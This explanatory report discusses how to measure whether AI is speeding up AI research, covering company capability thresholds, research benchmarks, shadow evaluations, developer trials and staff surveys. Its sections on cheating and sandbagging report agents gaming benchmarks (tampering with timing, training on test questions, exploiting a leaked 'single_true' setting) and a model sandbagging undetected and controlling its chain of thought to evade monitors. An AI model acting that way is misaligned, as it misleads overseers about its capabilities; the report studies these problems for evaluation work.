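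This laboratory has almost certainly crossed OpenAI's High level, which is defined as the equivalent of giving every researcher an assistant. The laboratory's progress has doubled, and assistants alone probably wouldn't speed it up that much. It is still well short of the Critical level, which requires either progress five times as fast or an agent that is a superhuman scientist. The laboratory's agent never chooses an experiment, so it has not shown that it is one.

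It has also crossed Google DeepMind's acceleration level, assuming a doubling counts as substantial, but not the automation level. It hasn't met Amazon's threshold either, because the laboratory still needs its researchers. Microsoft's rating would depend on how much the agents can do alone.

Under Anthropic's policy, the laboratory does not meet the substitution test but probably meets the acceleration test. The last condition is in doubt because, if the whole gain came from automating coding and little coding is left to automate, the trend may not lead to further acceleration. Careful assessors could accept the same measurements and still disagree about this. Whether the laboratory meets the old entry-level threshold would depend on what its junior staff do. If they only carry out experiments that senior colleagues have chosen, agents may already be able to replace them.

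Giving up the agents would halve the laboratory's progress. Laying off 100 of its 200 researchers would probably slow it less, unless the remaining 100 couldn't choose experiments quickly enough to keep the chips in use. The laboratory has therefore probably crossed the workshop's Threshold One, but it is far from Threshold Two as long as the agents depend on skilled researchers to choose what to do.

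A company could reach Anthropic's highest threshold for AI research while still at OpenAI's High level and far below Critical. If its agents learned to choose experiments as well as people do, but no faster or better, it could meet Anthropic's substitution test and Google DeepMind's automation level without any further speed-up.

### What does "twice as fast" mean?

A "doubling" can refer to the speed of research or to the rate of progress, which are different things. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's threshold as a doubling of "the pace of progress", which Anthropic judged in August that it had not met. Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily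 double the rate of progress.

If effective scale normally grows 9-fold a year, doubling the pace means two years' normal growth in one year, or 81-fold. Someone might mistakenly double the 9 to get 18-fold, which is only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

AI-assisted research would have to provide most of that increase. If the company's compute still only triples each year, efficiency must grow 27-fold to reach an 81-fold total, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. So doubling overall progress through better algorithms alone requires tripling algorithmic progress. A smaller speedup would be enough if AI also brought in money for more chips, but then an assessor would have to decide how much of the extra compute to attribute to automated research.

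The choice of baseline also makes a large difference. Suppose models gained 8 index points a year until 2023, then 14 a year in 2024 and 2025 because people invented a new training method. A company now gaining 17 points a year would have more than doubled the early rate but would be only about 20% above the recent one. Anthropic uses the fastest sustained rate achieved without much AI help, which avoids crediting AI with the earlier jump. However, AI would then have to raise the rate to 28 points a year to count, and a company that had one unusually good period would face a higher bar than its rivals.

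A single impressive model doesn't establish a new rate of progress either. If a company normally releases a major model every six months and the next one arrives after three, its rate of progress has doubled for one generation, perhaps because of a lucky idea or a large purchase of chips. Waiting for two more generations would give better evidence, but even at the faster pace that would take six months, during which the company would make what used to be a year's worth of progress. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling, but it then has to rely on a forecast.

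An index of overall capability could also miss a narrow acceleration. Suppose progress triples in programming and mathematics, while other skills improve no faster than before. The index's average rate of progress would double if programming and mathematics made up half of it, but would rise by only 50% if they made up a quarter. A company using the first weighting would reach a 2x threshold and a company using the second would not, even though their models were improving equally fast at the skills most useful for AI research.

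The baseline, meaning how fast research would have progressed without AI, will become harder to estimate over time. Companies still have records from before AI contributed much to their research, but those records describe smaller models, fewer chips and easier problems. By 2028, the estimate may depend more on a growth model than on anything a company has observed. A company could run part of its research without AI to measure this rate, but this would be expensive, and the researchers in that group might have forgotten how to work without it.

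## What can tests on research tasks show?

A company can confirm that AI progress has doubled in speed only after the fact, but it can give a new model a research task as soon as training ends. The tester chooses the task, so she knows what a good result looks like and can find out how long a skilled person takes to achieve it. However, only some of a laboratory's work can be made into a timed, scored test, and the work that can't may matter more.

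### How a research benchmark works

A research benchmark consists of a task, a limit on time and computing power, and a scoring rule. Ideally, human experts attempt the same task under the same limits. Without their scores for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a high score is impressive or the task is just easy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple example based on NanoGPT, the small language model that METR used to study agents with larger budgets. The agent gets one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and a program that trains the model until it predicts text with a given accuracy. It has to reach the same accuracy in less time, by rewriting the code or changing the settings. The score is the share of training time it saves:

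score = (original training time − new training time) / original training time

An agent that leaves the training time unchanged scores 0%, and a score of 100% would mean training the model in zero time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original program.

In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours and one H100 to improve an open model at a task such as mathematics or programming. It chooses the training data and the method. The score shows how far it gets from the base model towards a reference version trained to follow instructions:

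score = (agent's result − base result) / (reference result − base result)

If the base model answers 20% of the questions correctly, the reference version 60% and the agent's version 50%, the agent scores 0.75. OpenAI caps the score at 1, so the test doesn't measure how far an agent surpasses the reference. Agents whose versions answered 60% and 80% of the questions correctly would both score 1.

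METR's RE-Bench compares agents with people more directly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven problems in machine learning research engineering that agents and human experts work on under time limits, with a program scoring the results.

The time limit can determine whether an agent or an expert scores higher. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 after two hours and 0.6 after eight, while an expert scores 0.1 after two hours and 0.9 after eight. The agent's score is five times the expert's at two hours but a third lower at eight. This can happen because the expert spends most of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code, which the agent reads in minutes before trying the standard improvements. Once the expert understands the problem, she can keep having ideas, while the agent may run out of them, as METR's agents did on NanoGPT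 after a few thousand dollars of spending. Real research projects take weeks, so results with long limits are usually more relevant to them.

Unlike a person, an agent given eight hours can also make four fresh two-hour attempts and submit the best. If each attempt has a 20% chance of a good result, four independent attempts have a 59% chance of producing at least one. This strategy requires a program that can identify the best attempt, which a benchmark always has but a research team often doesn't.

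### What the main tests measure

Testers have built benchmarks for many parts of the research cycle, mostly the parts where a program can check the result.

| Test | What the agent does | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solves seven research engineering problems | Human experts under time limits |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine learning competitions | Human leaderboards |
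| CORE-Bench | Reproduces published studies from their code and data | The published results |
| MLS-Bench | Improves the methods in machine learning systems | Expert human solutions |
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds the causes of 41 bugs in OpenAI's experiments | The fixes OpenAI's researchers found |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips | A working baseline program |
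| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model | The original training time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves an open model through further training | The base model and a reference version |

The competitions in MLE-bench come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 and now uses a revised version with 72 problems, including new ones from 2025 and 2026. The agent may test up to three solutions on the hidden test data and use the results to improve. OpenAI then ranks the agent's result against strong solutions that OpenAI generated beforehand using extra computing power. A score of 50% on the revised version therefore doesn't mean that the agent beat half of the human competitors.

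CORE-Bench tests the more basic skill of rerunning a published study and getting the same results. According to Anthropic, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. PaperBench also tests replication, but the agent has to write the code itself.

OpenAI's debugging test is probably the closest to ordinary laboratory work. All 41 bugs came from real experiments at the company, and experienced researchers had taken hours or days to solve them. OpenAI chose debugging partly because bugs can waste a lot of compute, and partly because finding them mostly requires searching through large amounts of information, which suits AI. The company expects models to improve at debugging before they improve at other research skills. The test also includes tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment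 without hints about what to look for.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September 2026, the equivalent of 32 bugs out of 41. This was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score but below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points. If we treat the bugs as a random sample of those at OpenAI, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a model could reach a threshold on this test through luck on two or three bugs.

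OpenAI ran the same five tests on GPT-6.2 Astra in November: debugging, KernelGen, NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite and the revised MLE-bench. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi calls the model's gain on NanoGPT a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from little help on a task to very helpful.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model. The new model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

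The size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so Anthropic warns against concluding that it can now train its models 52 times as fast. If a program wastes 98% of a chip's time, removing the waste makes it 50 times as fast. A company preparing an expensive training run will already have removed most of the waste it can find.

Anthropic considers the comparisons between models, and between models and the researcher, more informative, but how large the improvement looks still depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI's NanoGPT formula would score a 3x speedup at 67%, the researcher's 4x at 75%, and 52x at 98%. Claude's speedup grew about seventeenfold in a year, from 3x to 52x, while the share of time saved grew by about half, from 67% to 98%. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The multiple measures how much more training the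 same chips could do, and the percentage measures how much sooner a job of fixed size would finish.

Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of research. That seems fair if the comparison is with what a researcher can do in a working day. A researcher with a month might get well past 4x, though a month of their work would cost far more than running the model. The task fixes the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so it measures how well the model optimises something, not whether the model would have chosen to optimise it.

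### From fixed scores to open questions

Some tasks have a fixed scoring method but leave the agent to find its own approach. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected result was what the weak supervisor could do alone, and the highest was what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the two in a week. Agents running on Claude closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

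The agents designed every experiment, so the work involved more than tuning a program. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production. An agent that can see its score will find ways to raise it, and some of them will work only in the test setup.

Blind peer review is another way to judge research, and it doesn't need a fixed score. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana, wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that such results show much. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit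 many and report only the successes. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, called a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission.

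The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models can take on and how to control them. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ too much from what it can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had a computer with internet access, $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for chips and a five-day deadline, which the researchers later extended to six days.

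The authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both graders said the experiments were poorly justified and the writing was very hard to follow. The papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

The agents did all the engineering, however. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues had asked a dozen collaborators for predictions, and 9 of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the human authors.

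The agents did much worse at deciding which ideas to pursue. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents tended to start with their most ambitious idea, test it on a small dataset, drop it when the test failed and end up with the weakest idea on their list.

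The agents had plenty of warning from AI reviewers, to which they could send drafts. One reviewer was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It pointed out, as Nguyen later would, that a failure with six hand-designed statistics didn't prove that nothing would work. But it listed this among many minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. Both agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

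Kirgis and colleagues think the reviewers' comments could be useful for training. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, a developer could reward agents for work that the AI reviewer approves of. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The test would need to include good papers to show whether the reviewer can recognise them.

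Salvaggio cites this experiment in his argument that closed loops become repetitive. It supports his point about agents failing to abandon a bad approach, but it is very small, with five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the results don't seem to come from a single model or a badly designed agent. OpenAI has since released more capable models, and the researchers plan to test newer ones from Anthropic too.

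It is also unclear, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, how much frontier AI development depends on this kind of open-ended research. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, agents that fail to write an original paper could still do much of the work that improves models. But that work also requires deciding which fixes are worth the compute, and the agents in this experiment were poor at deciding when to give up on a direction.

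### From a high score to faster research

Nearly full marks on a debugging test like OpenAI's may not show how well a model would handle bugs in ordinary research. Researchers had already noticed every bug in the test and worked out its cause, which is how OpenAI can score the answers. In ordinary work, a researcher may not know that there is a bug. She sees a disappointing result and has to decide whether the idea is bad or the code is broken. The most harmful bugs may be those that produce a plausible result, because nobody looks for them.

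The gain also depends on how much time debugging takes. If a researcher spends one day in five on it, and an agent instantly does 78% of that work, her five days of work take about 4.2 days, an uplift of 1.18x. The uplift would fall to 1.11x if the agent mostly solved the easier bugs, and the 78% it solved accounted for only half of her debugging time. She would also lose some time checking the agent's wrong answers. But finding bugs early could save compute as well as labour, and a laboratory short of chips might value the compute more.

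Similarly, OpenAI says that success on NanoGPT, which involves training a small model quickly on one chip, does not show that an agent can design and carry out a frontier training run, or reduce the risk of one failing. A frontier run uses a whole cluster, and a mistake that would waste an hour on NanoGPT could waste weeks.

Tests of research judgement are much rarer than tests of engineering. In one, Anthropic compared models' choices of next step with the researcher's in 129 research sessions. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. The choice of sessions favoured the models, but the improvement is still informative because both models faced the same sessions. However, the experiment covers only a single step, and choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a project because the researcher has already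 decided what the session is about.

A test may stop being useful even if it covers the right skill. On SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source software, models' scores went from low single digits to saturation in two years. OpenAI has stopped using Monorepo-Bench, which it built from changes to its own code, because models saturated that too. Saturation can happen below 100%. Anthropic notes that benchmarks often contain ambiguous or unsolvable questions. If a tenth of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and a tester who doesn't know this may think the model still has room to improve.

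### Cheating and leaked answers

Agents can also score well without doing the task. On KernelGen, an agent might run the calculation on an ordinary processor instead of OpenAI's chip, or interfere with the program that measures the calculation's speed. On PostTrainBench Lite, it might train the model on the test questions. OpenAI uses a language model to check for cheating, and any attempt it flags scores zero.

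How the tester counts cheating affects the result. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the agent scores 50%. If she counts it as success, the agent scores 70%. If she excludes the 20 attempts, it scores 62.5% (50 of the remaining 80). Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the agent, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it never did. The choice matters even more for a time horizon if agents cheat mostly on long tasks, because there are fewer of those tasks and they determine where the curve falls.

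A model that cheats by finding a hole in the scoring program has shown skill, though not the skill the tester wanted to measure. It has also shown that a company can't trust it with unsupervised research. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating when they looked through their agents' code and records. Their agents made impressive claims at first, then withdrew them when the experiments failed.

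Sometimes answers leak without any dishonesty by the model. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to choose which of five proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI didn't tell it how many were right. Some early versions of GPT-6 Astra worked it out from a setting on the test computer whose name contained "single_true". Models may also remember material from training. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI thinks its score of 100% may be inflated. The same could happen on research benchmarks that use published papers or old competitions, which is one reason to use unpublished research questions.

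### When a model doesn't do its best

A model can also score below its ability, and doing so deliberately is called sandbagging. A misaligned model might have a reason to sandbag on research tests, because a high score could lead its developer to restrict it.

When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, the model did so without being caught. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so when nobody asks it to. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, and Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI says its evidence on evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them.

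A model that recognises a test might sandbag, but it might also try harder or follow the rules more carefully. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they would be graded, because this let the researchers explain exactly what they wanted and because they thought hiding the grading from capable models was becoming impractical. But awareness makes it harder to know whether a model would behave the same way in ordinary use. OpenAI measures how often models mention being graded or monitored in their chain of thought, which misses any model that recognises a test without writing it down.

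GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Some of its biology scores also fell slightly, and thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and did worse as a result, deliberately or not. He cites an outside evaluator that found large improvements in biology where OpenAI's own tests found few. This is suggestive, but results often differ between tests for ordinary reasons, such as the questions they contain or how often the model refuses to answer.

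Sandbagging may be harder to keep up in AI research than in biology. Few of a company's staff need a model's help with dangerous pathogens, so a low score on a biology test would seldom conflict with anyone's experience. But its researchers use the company's models every day, and would soon become suspicious of a model that failed to debug an experiment in a test but did so easily for them. To avoid suspicion, the model would have to hold back in its daily work too, which would remove much of the speedup that the company was worried about for as long as the sandbagging continued.

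Honest models can also score below their ability because of how they are tested. An agent may have too little time, poor tools or a bug in the software that runs it. OpenAI dropped OPQA, a test based on research bottlenecks at the company, after finding that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Before that, a low score on OPQA would have looked reassuring even if the impossible problems had caused it.

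### Ruling a capability in or out

A low score can rule out a capability only if the test is easier than the real work and the model tried its best with adequate tools. Kinniment and colleagues used this reasoning in their 2023 tests of autonomous replication. On NanoGPT, likewise, an agent that made a serious attempt and still couldn't speed up a small training run on one chip would be very unlikely to manage the design of a frontier run on its own.

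The shadow evaluations differ because writing an original conference paper in six days may be harder than much of the work that improves models. The failures are good evidence that those agents couldn't yet replace a capable researcher on an open-ended project. But the same agents did the engineering without trouble, so the failures are little evidence against a large speedup. A researcher who chose the direction herself and left the experiments to the agents might get a great deal done.

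A high score proves that a model can do the real work only if the test is at least as hard as that work in every way that matters. None of these tests comes close to this for full automation. They are better evidence of the kind of ability in OpenAI's High threshold, which requires help comparable to that of a mid-career research engineer, because finding bugs and speeding up code are a large part of that engineer's job.

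Even a much better test of the model couldn't measure how much it would accelerate a company's AI research, because that also depends on how the company uses the model and whether it has enough chips and reviewers to keep up. thezvi thinks OpenAI's tests don't give a great picture by themselves, but are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

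## How much faster does AI make real research work?

An engineer knows how long a job took with an AI agent, but not how long it would have taken without one. Measuring AI's effect requires an estimate of that second number. A randomised trial is the best way to get one, because chance decides which jobs get AI, so the jobs done with and without it should be about equally hard. Work records, output counts and staff surveys have no such comparison, so they depend more on guesses about what would have happened without AI.

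### METR's developer trials

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced developers who maintain large open-source software projects. It randomly assigned each of their tasks, such as fixing a bug, to be done with or without AI, and compared how long the tasks took.

AI made the developers about 20% slower on average, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster (Kwa 2026, a METR note). The experts whom METR asked for forecasts had also expected AI to save time. Some of them expected a smaller benefit because experienced maintainers already work efficiently, or because AI struggles to navigate large projects, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by METR's Joel Becker.

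One possible explanation is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Becker recalled that most had used language models before, but that far fewer knew Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Kwa also thinks inexperience was part of the reason. But Becker watched recordings of the developers' screens and found their instructions to the AI generally reasonable and sometimes better than his own.

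The slowdown is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. The models the developers used were much less capable than current ones, and people who have worked on the same project for years need less help than most. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is more relevant, because most of the later evidence includes somebody's opinion of how much AI helped.

METR then ran a follow-up with newer models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February 2026, the new data suggest that AI now speeds developers up materially. But METR also concluded that this kind of trial was no longer reliable, for two reasons.

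First, some developers refused to take part, or kept certain jobs out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the others. AI would cut her total time from 10 hours to 7.5. But if she enters only the five jobs that AI doesn't speed up, the trial would show no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

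Second, many developers now run several agents at once. A developer might start three jobs together and finish all of them in two hours, when each would have taken her an hour by hand. Each job took twice as long from start to finish, but she did three hours of work in two.

METR has been looking for alternatives. One, listed in its *Notes*, used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to put an upper bound on the productivity gain. The transcripts can help estimate how long the agent's work would have taken by hand. This gives an upper bound because staff might never have done that work without an agent.

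### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures agents' success on jobs that its researchers give them. OpenAI groups the jobs by how long it estimates a person would need, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. The success rate leaves out jobs whose outcome is uncertain. If 40 jobs in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, though the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

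OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Most of the rates below come from OpenAI's summary, but those for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

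| Task | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

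These differences make the trend hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026). If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on the hardest coding jobs, a team that went from delegating only those coding jobs to delegating 39% monitoring and 61% coding would still see its overall success rate rise from 25% to 46%. Researchers may also give an agent harder jobs as they come to trust it, which would hide some of its improvement.

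A success rate also doesn't measure how much time an agent saves. Suppose a job takes a researcher three hours by hand. She spends 20 minutes explaining it to an agent and checking the result, and does the job herself if the agent fails. At the March success rate of 23%, the job takes her 2.6 hours on average, a speedup of 1.13x. At October's 46%, it takes just under two hours, a speedup of 1.54x. If explaining and checking take an hour instead, the October speedup falls to 1.15x, and in March the agent would have made her 10% slower. This is one way a tool that often works can still slow people down, as in METR's first trial. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so explaining and checking may well take an hour.

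The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the company data discredit the steepest forecasts of AI progress, and that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks. He finds that the length of the jobs OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's time horizons implied.

The gap between benchmark results and real work is large. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, but half a year later OpenAI's agents still failed on more than half of two-to-four-hour jobs. Some of the gap comes from how METR measures, since it times people who are new to a project and uses tasks with clear scoring rules. METR also found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.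 Naam makes a good case against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over at work. Still, the agents' success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast progress by most standards if changes in how people delegate work don't explain too much of it.

OpenAI's researchers are also using agents much more. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Infobae reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. But running time is an input to research, and this total includes time agents spend on bad ideas.

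People still supplied nearly all the important ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

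### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026, which measures how much of the work AI does rather than how often it succeeds. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work at level 4, where it does most of a task under supervision. At level 3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.

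By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August, and none was at level 5 (full autonomy).

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It grouped the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating.

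Claude both collected the evidence and judged its own share of the work. Two copies of the same model may well both interpret "most of a task" generously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. People could check Claude's judgments by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves.

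The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests, because the index counts only work at level 4 or above. If a company had 100 equally important kinds of work, all at level 3, and 26 of them moved up to level 4, the index would rise from 0% to 26%, but the average level would rise only from 3 to 3.26.

The index can't easily be converted into a speed-up either, because the same score is compatible with different speed-ups. Suppose Claude's 26% of the work used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none. If nothing else changed, the staff would get 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74). If AI also halved the time for the 64% or so of the work at level 3, they would get about 2.4 times as much done (1/0.42).

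### Counting code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

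AI can write more lines of code than a person would for the same task. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa uses 1.83 as a shaky central estimate, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4 times as much useful code. But he doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level within two quarters. Newer models don't seem to write much longer code than earlier ones.

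People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have written before. Kwa says staff at METR now chart the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, for example, or redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic hadn't planned to spend four years of an engineer's time on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of work.

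For this reason, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. One reader objected that good companies review code before merging it, so they would merge a lot of low-value code only if their standards had collapsed. This objection seems too strong, because reviewers check whether code works and is readable, and code can pass both tests without helping the research much.

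Counting experiments is a little better, since experiments are closer to the goal of research. OpenAI says the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction is sensible because it excludes extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

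METR (2026) got lower estimates from a wider group of technical workers. These workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

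The main problem with all these surveys is that respondents have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. In METR's trial, tasks took about 1.2 times as long with AI, but developers thought they had taken about 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated AI's benefit by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. Anthropic's staff know the tools far better than the developers in METR's trial did, so there is no particular reason to expect the same error, but even a smaller one would matter.

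Respondents may also understand the question differently. Redwood Research points out that "four times as productive" could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, or as having four times as many staff. The first is worth much more, because some problems can't be divided among four people. The phrase could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which counts tasks that people did only because AI made them easy. Redwood would rather have careful answers from employees who understand these differences than an average over all employees, and it would prefer an outside organisation to ask the questions.

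OpenAI instead asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. These are still opinions about a hypothetical, but they compare agents with resources that research managers already budget for. In another poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a 2024 model.

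### From faster tasks to faster progress

Even a perfect measurement of how much AI speeds up certain tasks wouldn't tell us how much it speeds up AI progress. Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and doesn't help with the other 20%. By Amdahl's law, the same work now takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so she works about 3.6 times as fast:

1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

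This assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work. If she can make good use of extra output from the faster tasks, she gains more. Economists often model this with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each input to the power of its share of the work and multiplies the results. It gives a gain of 10^0.8, or about 6.3x.

Research also needs compute. If labour and compute have equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula, and compute stays the same, research speeds up only by the square root of the gain in labour, so a 3.6x gain in labour makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If labour can't replace compute as easily as the formula assumes, the gain is smaller.

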